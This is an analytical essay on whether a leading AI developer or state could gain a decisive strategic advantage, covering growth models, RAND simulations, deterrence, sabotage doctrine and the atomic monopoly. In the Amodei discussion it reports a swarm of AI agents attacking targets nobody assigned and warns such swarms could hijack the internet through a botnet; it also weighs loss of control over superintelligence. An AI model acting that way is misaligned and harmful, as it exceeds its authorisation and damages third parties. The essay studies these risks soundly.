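Davidson expected Germany to get AI about as good as the leader's once software stopped improving rapidly. If building a robot economy took many more years, Germany would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected rapid software progress and the construction of the robot economy to overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful productive capacity before its rivals had comparable AI. Davidson agreed that this would be enough, but doubted that factories could multiply so fast.

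Davidson had tried a similar calculation for a single company. The world's stock of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. To outgrow the rest of the world in that time, its capital would have to double about every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that capital would double in about a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months.

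He later decided to count the time from when software stops improving rapidly, because the company would by then have far better AI and more experience with robots. This made success more plausible to him, but he still thought it would probably fail. A company with a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, both of which he considered plausible, would need more than ten doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Kokotajlo gave a probability of between 5 and 50 per cent that superintelligent AI would develop something as powerful as self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months.

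Existing companies might slow the race. Davidson suggested that if the leader offered ASML poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson answered that such companies already guard against hacking by keeping data on offline machines, and that ASML had built its factories with many years of its suppliers' output. He found it more convincing when Kokotajlo suggested that a leader able to sabotage every rival for years would leave ASML with nobody else to wait for. But the economic lead was supposed to give the leader the power to stop other projects, and in this case the lead would depend on that power.

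### RAND's simulations

Davidson does not estimate how often these forces would produce lasting dominance. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) is a study for the research organisation RAND that includes the same forces in a model of two economic blocs, which Sytsma ran 4,000 times. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no realistic policy would let the follower restore the balance. It gives the leader far greater resources, but not necessarily the will or the ability to coerce anyone.

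The leader begins with better AI, wider use of AI and more hardware, and keeps these outside advantages for between three months and two years. After they fade, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens (the letters here are simpler than Sytsma's):

dx/dt = p·x + b·z

dz/dt = c·x + q·z

- *x* is the technology gap, meaning how much better the leader's AI is, on a logarithmic scale.
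- *z* is the deployment gap, meaning how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI, on the same kind of scale.
- *p* is negative if the technology gap tends to close by itself, because followers copy, and positive if it tends to widen, because better AI helps to build better AI.
- *q* does the same for the deployment gap. It is always negative in the study.
- *b* is how much using AI widely helps to improve it.
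- *c* is how much better AI leads to wider use.

The follower catches up if *p* + *q* is below zero and *p* × *q* is greater than *b* × *c*. Suppose *p* and *q* are both −0.2. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, the gaps halve about every seven years. If *b* and *c* are both 0.9, the gaps double about once a year, even though each gap would shrink without the other. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that was 1.2 times as good is 1.4 times as good after one doubling and 2.1 times as good after two. Sytsma therefore concludes that an economy can pull away permanently without an intelligence explosion.

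Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but does not guarantee that followers catch up. The leader can spend its higher income on data centres, learn from running more AI on them and raise its income further. The strength of this loop depends on how much of its income the leader invests. Sytsma considered amounts from 0.3 per cent of national output a year, roughly today's spending on cloud computing, to 10 per cent, as in a wartime mobilisation.

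The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace people in every task. Followers cannot form new alliances, and the coefficients never change, so no technological ceiling stops the gap from widening. An extension in which AI replaces people only imperfectly still allows lasting dominance.

About half of the runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about 21 per cent, the follower was on course to catch up. In the other 28 per cent, the gap was growing too slowly to reach 100-fold, and the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often followers caught up, but it made large gaps more common. A three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 39 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on how fast investment responded, and a two-year head start did so in 58 to 62 per cent.

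These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the coefficients. The range for *p* ran from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62 per cent of the draws were positive. In this model, any positive *p* makes the gaps widen. The results look very different once the runs are split by the sign of *p*, with approximate counts worked out from Sytsma's totals:

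| Technology gap, left to itself | Runs | Follower on course to catch up | Slow divergence | 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widens (*p* above 0) | 2,500 | none | 560 | 1,942 |
| Closes (*p* below 0) | 1,500 | 840 | 570 | 82 |

A 100-fold gap appeared in about 78 per cent of the runs with a positive *p*, but in only about 5 per cent of those with a negative *p*. Of the 82 exceptions, 80 came from the loop between income and hardware.

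The follower's chance of recovering also depended on the sign of *p*. Once the leader was five times as rich, Sytsma let the follower respond with a package of measures such as restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 per cent of the cases with a positive *p* and in 68 per cent of the others. At its strongest, it still prevented the gap in only 12 per cent of the cases with a positive *p*.

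### Rates that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured *p* for AGI. Sytsma derived the upper limit from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. The calculation assumes a fourfold speed-up, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. Davidson and Kokotajlo were arguing about the last assumption, and if none of the extra speed remained, the upper limit would be zero. The calculation gives the speed at which a leader with automated research would pull away, but *p* multiplies an existing gap, so the two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

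The other end of the range is based on evidence about how quickly older technical knowledge lost its value. At −0.30, the technology gap halves in a little over two years. Sytsma found no empirical precedent for *b* or *c*, and tried values across the full range from 0 to 1.

Diffusion is much faster in Gan's model. Copying closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. At that rate, copying alone would halve the gap in six and a half months. But Gan inferred both figures from a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need about a year to catch a leader that had stopped advancing. In a simpler version of the model, changing the assumed lag from four months to eight lowers the share of progress due to copying from 94 to 58 per cent.

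National income records, which reflect the spread of technology in general, suggest much slower catching up. The economists Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian once estimated that low-income countries were closing the income gap with richer ones at 0.7 per cent a year, which would halve it in about a century. That figure needs caution because they have since revisited the subject in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026). Countries also differ in how well they use the technology they can obtain. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access to AI than on capacity. A rate estimated from poor countries may therefore be of little use for predicting how fast China could copy the United States, or Germany could copy either.

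Davidson's and Kokotajlo's positions imply different trends in how many months followers take to reproduce the leader's advances. As the leader's research accelerates, that delay should stay about the same if copying runs at human speed, but shrink in proportion if followers' AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

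## Whether a more capable AI could disarm or deter its rivals

Economic growth would take years to decide a contest between countries, but the leader in Bostrom's example has three months. In so short a time it would have to act on its rivals directly. The proposed routes fall into four groups:

| Route | What the leader needs | What could keep a rival going |
|---|---|---|
| Buying up or withholding scarce inputs, such as advanced chips | Control of supplies that rivals cannot replace before the lead runs out | Existing stocks, home production, more efficient software |
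| Legal or diplomatic pre-emption, such as export bans, treaties or offers of shared benefits | Legal authority over the rival, or allies who keep to the same terms | Governments that refuse the terms |
| Disrupting rivals' computers | Access to every important system, and a way to keep it out of use | Backups and offline machines |
| Military threat or attack | Weapons that rivals cannot stop, and protection from retaliation | Surviving nuclear forces |

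A company could buy chips, and with good enough AI it could attack other companies' computers. Only a state can ban exports or threaten war, and a state that did so on a company's behalf could also take control of the company.

Withholding inputs such as chips can preserve a lead, but it slows a rival more reliably than it stops one. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. But Ho and colleagues estimate that software efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival with a thirty-sixth of the computing used for today's best model could match that model in two years if it kept up with research methods, though the leader's models would have improved by then.

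Diplomacy works on countries that want something from the leader. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies combine "robust military superiority" with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI among a widening group of supporters. Such an offer might isolate a rival, but it could not compel a large nuclear power that refused it.

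Cyberattacks have a poor record of disarming opponents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had very large effects. That record may be out of date, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network unaided, though nobody was defending it. A leader would still have to reach every important copy of a rival's model, including those on offline machines, and stop the rival from restoring them.

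### The case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), describes research so fast that it repeatedly upsets the balance of deterrence, for instance by producing an impenetrable missile defence. Once AI solves robotics, robot factories would multiply and economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. Within a decade at most, the leading side would have a far larger economy, with enough factories to make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner granted that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow the process, but held that a decisive military advantage does not require godlike advances. He compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons and wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", in a passage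 quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

The argument combines advances that would take very different lengths of time. A leader might design a better missile defence within months. Making billions of drones would require new factories, mines and power stations, and rivals could watch their construction for years.

Amodei's recent argument is more defensive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The other is an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet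 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If agents could do this by accident, a government could presumably do something similar on purpose, though damage on that scale to a shared network would also hurt the attacker.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes a warning from Amodei's discussion of China that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies" if they took the lead, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Amodei's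 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first and also proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

This plan relies on the lead to provide time for safety, but the lead looks too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months, and thinks it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models. Even 18 months would cover one extra year but not two, so the plan needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China. A democracy that used its whole lead for safety would also have no lead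 left to use for dominating others.

Neither government has welcomed the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (reported in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI and uphold an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep pace with China, but thinks the argument that a Chinese lead in AI would bring Chinese military domination skips steps. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. A difference in capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard would not do. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons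 and infrastructure with software that American systems could not detect or counter.

### Whether one step ahead is enough

A rival a few months behind might have something close to superintelligence, whereas Aschenbrenner speaks of those who have it and those who don't. If domination takes a lead of 15 levels, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a six-month lead would be enough only if AI gained a level about every 12 days.

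They give several reasons to expect that a small lead would bring little power. According to a historical study they cite, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has been too slow to suggest that AI will soon mass-produce them. Catching up may also be easier than moving ahead. If each further increase in data and computing brings a smaller improvement, the leader needs more of both than a follower does to improve by the same amount. The follower can also distil the leader's model by training its own on the outputs.

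Stealing the model would close the gap more abruptly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, with the highest able to withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring them to four or five. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider the question settled, and they accept that AI might help companies secure their networks or make algorithms so much more efficient that large leads open up.

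Their doubts apply better to drones than to cyberattacks. An intruder either gets into a network or fails, so a slightly better model can turn failure into success, and software doesn't need a factory. Chhabra therefore thinks that six to nine months of superior cyber capability matters a great deal for national security. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Both can be right, since a few months could be enough to penetrate a rival's systems but far too short to equip an army. But a rival whose own AI is only slightly worse would probably find and repair many of the same weaknesses, and the leader could not know in advance which ones the rival had missed.

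### Removing the threat of nuclear retaliation

The leader would also have to survive a nuclear-armed rival's response. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid jump in military capability and undermined rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems or intervene before it was complete. A state can also deter a stronger nuclear power even if it would lose a war. They write that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing even one major city.

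Without missile defence, a first strike would have to be almost perfect to disarm a rival with a large nuclear arsenal. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the leader can destroy each one before launch with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that none survives is *p*^300. If *p* is 99 per cent, three warheads survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the leader would need a *p* of about 99.96 per cent. If *p* were 99 per cent and a missile defence stopped 99 per cent of the surviving warheads, the chance that none reached its target would rise from 5 to 97 per cent.

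Both figures assume that failures are independent. An AI that disabled the rival's command system might stop every launch at once, but a single unnoticed backup could leave the whole force usable. The leader could rehearse in simulations but never test the full attack, so it would have to trust its AI's estimate of *p* in a war where one mistake would destroy a city.

AI could weaken deterrence well before anyone was that confident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how it might locate submarines and missiles, or guide autonomous weapons that strike command centres very quickly. Merely believing that an adversary had these abilities might be enough to undermine deterrence. A state that fears losing its weapons has reason to keep them ready to launch sooner and to treat ambiguous warnings as an attack. A leader in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without becoming able to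 win one.

### Why the race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states know this and care above all about their survival. An American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, which would have good reason to steal its results or attack it. They would keep pace if spying worked, and might go to war to stop the project if it failed. The leading state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would do, if it hid its progress, or if its rivals expected to win themselves. But rivals without that understanding would not be racing, a project of this size would be hard to hide, and rivals who expected to win would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

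A leader that avoided war would still have to keep control of an AI able to defeat every army in the world. The few people in charge of that AI would also have power over their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

Whether the race is self-defeating depends on the size of these risks. In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20 per cent risk that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. A state concerned with its survival would therefore race. The example leaves out war. If racing also carried a separate risk of a disastrous war, it would be more dangerous than stopping once that risk passed about 11 per cent.

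Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

Hold back: 10*q*

Race: 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

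Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, so very little trust is enough. But the threshold is this low because they think a lone winner gains little. If winning alone were worth 9, holding back would be better only when *q* was above one half.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs are less favourable to restraint. After they allow for the risks of racing and the doubts about a decisive advantage, a state gets 3 if both states hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better whatever the rival does. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on their other claims, that restraint makes rivals less likely to race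 and that deterrence or enforceable agreements can change the payoffs.

### Sabotage before the leader wins

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, proposes using rivals' power to interfere with each other's AI projects to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect others to derail the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would cost far less than the huge investment needed to race and would be less likely to fail. If every major power understood this, none would bid for dominance. As Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains,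 the wider strategy also includes nonproliferation, such as preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips, and staying competitive enough that nobody else builds superintelligence first.

The threat can work only if rivals notice the project in time. Katzke and Futerman expect them to, because a state can monitor a project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Since 2026, it can also read what the companies publish. Amodei has announced that AI is speeding up AI development, so every major government must know about the trend.

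A rival would find it much easier to notice a trend than to know when to act on it. It could judge the size of a data centre from its energy use but learn little about the software inside, and a software-driven explosion could happen on chips that the leader already owns. In the earlier example of a follower three months behind, most of the gap in software efficiency opened after the first year. A rival that waited for clear proof would have only a few months left to act, while one that attacked earlier would be relying on a forecast that might be wrong.

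Such forecasts could cause a war even if no decisive advantage was possible. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warns that expectations about the future make countries behave unpredictably and create many chances for misunderstanding. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

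The threat must also be credible, which depends partly on how much damage an attack would do. A follower three months behind has to delay the leader by only three months to catch up, but it may have to attack many sites repeatedly. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions vary. Destroying a data centre removes its chips, but the leader can load a saved copy of its model at another.

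Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think better defences might weaken the milder threats first. State-backed projects could use large numbers of AIs to find and repair flaws, and better surveillance might expose saboteurs. Missile strikes would then be the only effective threat left, and a single mistake about what was happening in a data centre could start a war. The other side may or may not retaliate. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. That expectation makes the threat more believable, but it also makes an attacker more likely to carry it out and set off the escalation it had ruled out.

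Deterrence also requires the leader to believe that its rivals would attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the main governments would need to share the view that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or a path to dominance. A leader that thought its rivals were unconvinced would go ahead. Even if everyone agreed, algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed enormous data centres to surpass today's most advanced AI, leaving rivals with no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development for a time but not to stop it permanently.

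The threat is therefore most credible against a project that advances slowly at a few visible sites. If capabilities jumped suddenly in a project spread over many data centres, rivals might learn too late or do too little damage. This leaves a gap in *The Manhattan Trap*'s argument, because a decisive advantage requires a rapid jump, which is also the hardest kind of advance to stop. Yet a leader that expected such a jump could not be sure of surprising its rivals.

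Strategists at RAND disagree about whether to rely on sabotage. Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome to which the players' best choices lead. Root also finds that adding dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the model could create conditions for cooperation. *Promoting Stability*, from the newsletter of RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AI, rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition without disaster. It would strengthen its own AI systems against attack and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled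 weapons, without trying to win a race or slow anyone down. If this made even a superior AI less useful as a weapon, it would weaken the case for a decisive advantage without an attack on anyone.

### Simulation games

Researchers have studied the race to develop radically transformative AI through games in which people play rival governments. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues on one series of these games, Intelligence Rising, in which runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that a state that is behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its autonomy, because it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

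This is weak evidence of how states would behave. Participants lose nothing by starting a war in a game, and they know from the outset that the leader is dangerous because the scenario assumes that AI transforms the world. The games show that people often choose to attack under these assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

RAND has played many more games, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports hundreds of simulations. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, a facilitator acts as national security adviser while participants respond to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That belief could make conflict more likely whether or not it is correct.

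Another set of games is relevant to how quickly governments would react to sabotage. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger over AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to establish who was responsible and to agree on a response in time. This confusion would help a saboteur avoid retaliation, but it would also weaken deterrence, because a government that does not know why its data centre failed may not realise that the sabotage was a warning to stop.

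### Planning without knowing which side is right

The US government has to make decisions before anyone can settle these disagreements. RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) proposes a strategy for that situation. It sets out seven possible strategies, each of which depends on unresolved assumptions and has its own characteristic way of going wrong, and warns that committing to one too early or too late would close off others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the seven:

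- *Dominance*: the United States leads and suppresses other programmes.
- *Co-development*: a consortium that includes China builds safe superintelligence together.
- *Preparedness*: informal coordination and the ability to recover from AI incidents.
- *Moratorium*: a verifiable worldwide halt above agreed thresholds.
- *Deterrence*: the United States stops its own development above a threshold and prevents or destroys foreign programmes that go further.
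- *Continuity of society*: protected settlements in case every other strategy fails.
- *Acceleration*: markets and rapid development produce safety as a by-product.

One of the paper's five main uncertainties is whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Acting alone may make sense if such an advantage is possible and the United States could keep it. But if the spread of technology or something else rules it out, no single actor can dictate terms to the world. Another uncertainty is whether technology controls can suppress rival programmes. The two questions are linked, because the methods a leader would use to suppress a follower might also let the follower stop the leader.

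In the meantime, RAND recommends investments that would be useful under several strategies. They include better information about AI and computing at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, emergency plans and reformed security institutions. Better information about foreign computing, for example, would help the United States enforce a treaty and choose targets for sabotage. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that keeping options open will require a lot of money, and thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy now.

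Some options will close sooner than others. A moratorium or a programme of deterrence is easier to enforce while advanced AI still needs enormous data centres, and dominance is possible only while the United States has a lead. China cannot easily tell whether the United States is preparing for dominance or only keeping that option open, so it may respond to both in the same way.

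## What past technological leads show

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No state has come closer to the position Bostrom describes, yet the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. How much this counts against the argument depends on whether the United States was unable to stop it or chose not to.

### The American nuclear monopoly

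The American lead in building the atomic bomb came more from money than from ideas. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop the weapon, and that in 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in theory. They sent their main report to Washington, where the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The US government committed itself fully only after a physicist from the British project flew over to find out what had happened. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three.

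The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted about four years. American leaders expected it to last longer. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) describes a series of intelligence estimates that put the first Soviet bomb later than it came. A state that overestimates how long its lead will last has less reason to use it before it ends.

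For most of those years the United States also had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. In a 1949 speech excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only a few officials and senior officers could answer.

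Participants in Katja Grace's discussion group disagreed about whether so few bombs would have been enough. One thought that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities in the first year, replaced its bombs quickly and dominated the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

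The second view fits the small stockpile better, but the stockpile was small partly by choice. By Ord's figures, at the end of the war the uranium plants alone could supply a bomb every two months, and the plutonium plants produced more bombs at about a third of the cost. A government that meant to use its monopoly would presumably have built faster than the United States did in 1946 and 1947.

American politics also held the government back. Truman ordered a stop to atomic bombing the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to an account published by CrimeReads, Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, later found that the government had no policy on when it might use atomic bombs again, and that it was unclear who could give the order. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among military planners, but that its supporters often spoke of it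 cryptically because it conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking first.

Truman hoped the nuclear monopoly would bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but he did not foresee how angrily Stalin would react to a weapon that upset the balance of power. The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused because its opponents could outvote it in the United Nations. The monopoly gave the United States both a threat and something to offer, but neither persuaded the Soviet Union to stop building its own bomb.

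This is one government's decision about one rival, which had been its ally until 1945. It shows that a leader can hold back, but it is very little evidence of how often one would. The same government had used the bomb on Japan within a month of the first test. Someone who began with no opinion about how often a monopolist attacks its rival, and then learned of a single case of restraint, would still put the chance of an attack next time at one in three. That estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second.

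### What the spies contributed

Soviet agents obtained an enormous amount of information about the American and British projects, about 10,000 typed pages by one estimate. Ord lists what they learned and when:

- In September 1941 they sent Moscow a summary of the British report, at about the time American scientists first heard of its results.
- In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb.
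- In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, the design dropped on Nagasaki.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. By that estimate, the Soviet Union would have ended the American nuclear monopoly even without espionage, but after five or six years instead of four.

Knowing how to build a bomb was evidently only part of the task. After Fuchs's description arrived, the Soviet project still needed almost four years to test one, because it had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. The United States and Britain had tried to deny it uranium by buying up ore, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade supply. The shortage hindered the project, but uranium is also plentiful in poorer ore, and stocks captured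 in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, although its scientists had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory.

Stealing an AI model would be more like stealing a finished bomb than a blueprint, but the thief would still need chips to run it, much as the Soviet Union needed uranium and reactors to build its bomb in the 1940s. A rival that already had the chips could catch up in a few weeks, while the Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States.

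Rivals learned some of the most useful information without spies. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the scientific journals. Ord considers the fact that a bomb was possible one of the most important secrets, because no government wanted to spend a fortune on a project that might fail. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that fact to everyone, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. An AI project that used its lead openly would likewise show its rivals what they could achieve, much as OpenAI's published graph did for reasoning models.

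Ord thinks that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. That would leave almost no lead to use for safety research, so he argues that this research has to proceed alongside the project's other work. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, helped by a large existing network and many communist sympathisers abroad, and that the other powers in the race barely tried.

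### Bostrom's table of races

The bomb is one of the six technologies from which Bostrom took his range of one to sixty months. Four of the six appear below, with the year in which each country first had the technology:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
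| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

The other two, human spaceflight and missiles with several separately aimed warheads, had the shortest and longest leads. Yuri Gagarin flew about a month before the first American astronaut, and the Soviet Union took five years to match the American missiles.

These gaps support Bostrom's point that a transition lasting weeks would probably involve only one project, but they come from a contest between two superpowers, each determined not to fall behind. The gap between the second country and the third was usually much longer, and China tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States. A leader in AI with only one serious rival might therefore be months ahead of that rival and many years ahead of everyone else. Some followers also had help, and Britain's date for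 missiles is the year it obtained Polaris missiles bought from the United States.

The size of a lead also depends on which achievement counts as catching up. The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but drew most of its energy from fission, and Ord notes that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The American lead was one year if the 1953 test counts and three years if it doesn't. Disputes about when one AI model has "matched" another also come from using different standards.

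When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, the Americans had 170 bombs and so still had an overwhelming advantage in numbers. None of the other technologies in the table gave its first owner even a brief chance to disarm its nearest rival. For about four months only the Soviet Union could launch satellites, and the main result was that the United States hurried to launch its own.

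### Thirty-year leads

Leads of a few years were never enough to conquer the world, but longer ones might have been. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts starts from that possibility. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. He still put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more, though many people inferred from such gradual progress that none could.

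He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A squadron fighting aircraft 30 years older would be limited only by the ammunition it could carry. A few advanced states divided most of the world among themselves, and each failed to take all of it mainly because the others resisted. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace. If it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

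Kokotajlo warned that he was no historian, and readers disputed several of his examples. He had imagined the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910, but one reader replied that its tanks would run out of fuel because the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied them. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where American forces fought opponents armed largely with weapons left over from the 1980s and the war still ended in political defeat. Another objected that a new battleship design brought little lasting advantage, because every country with enough shipyards switched to it and the arms race started over. These replies show that the value of a 30-year lead depends on fuel, factories and political aims as well as on the quality of the weapons, though they do not refute the idea that such a lead is enormous.

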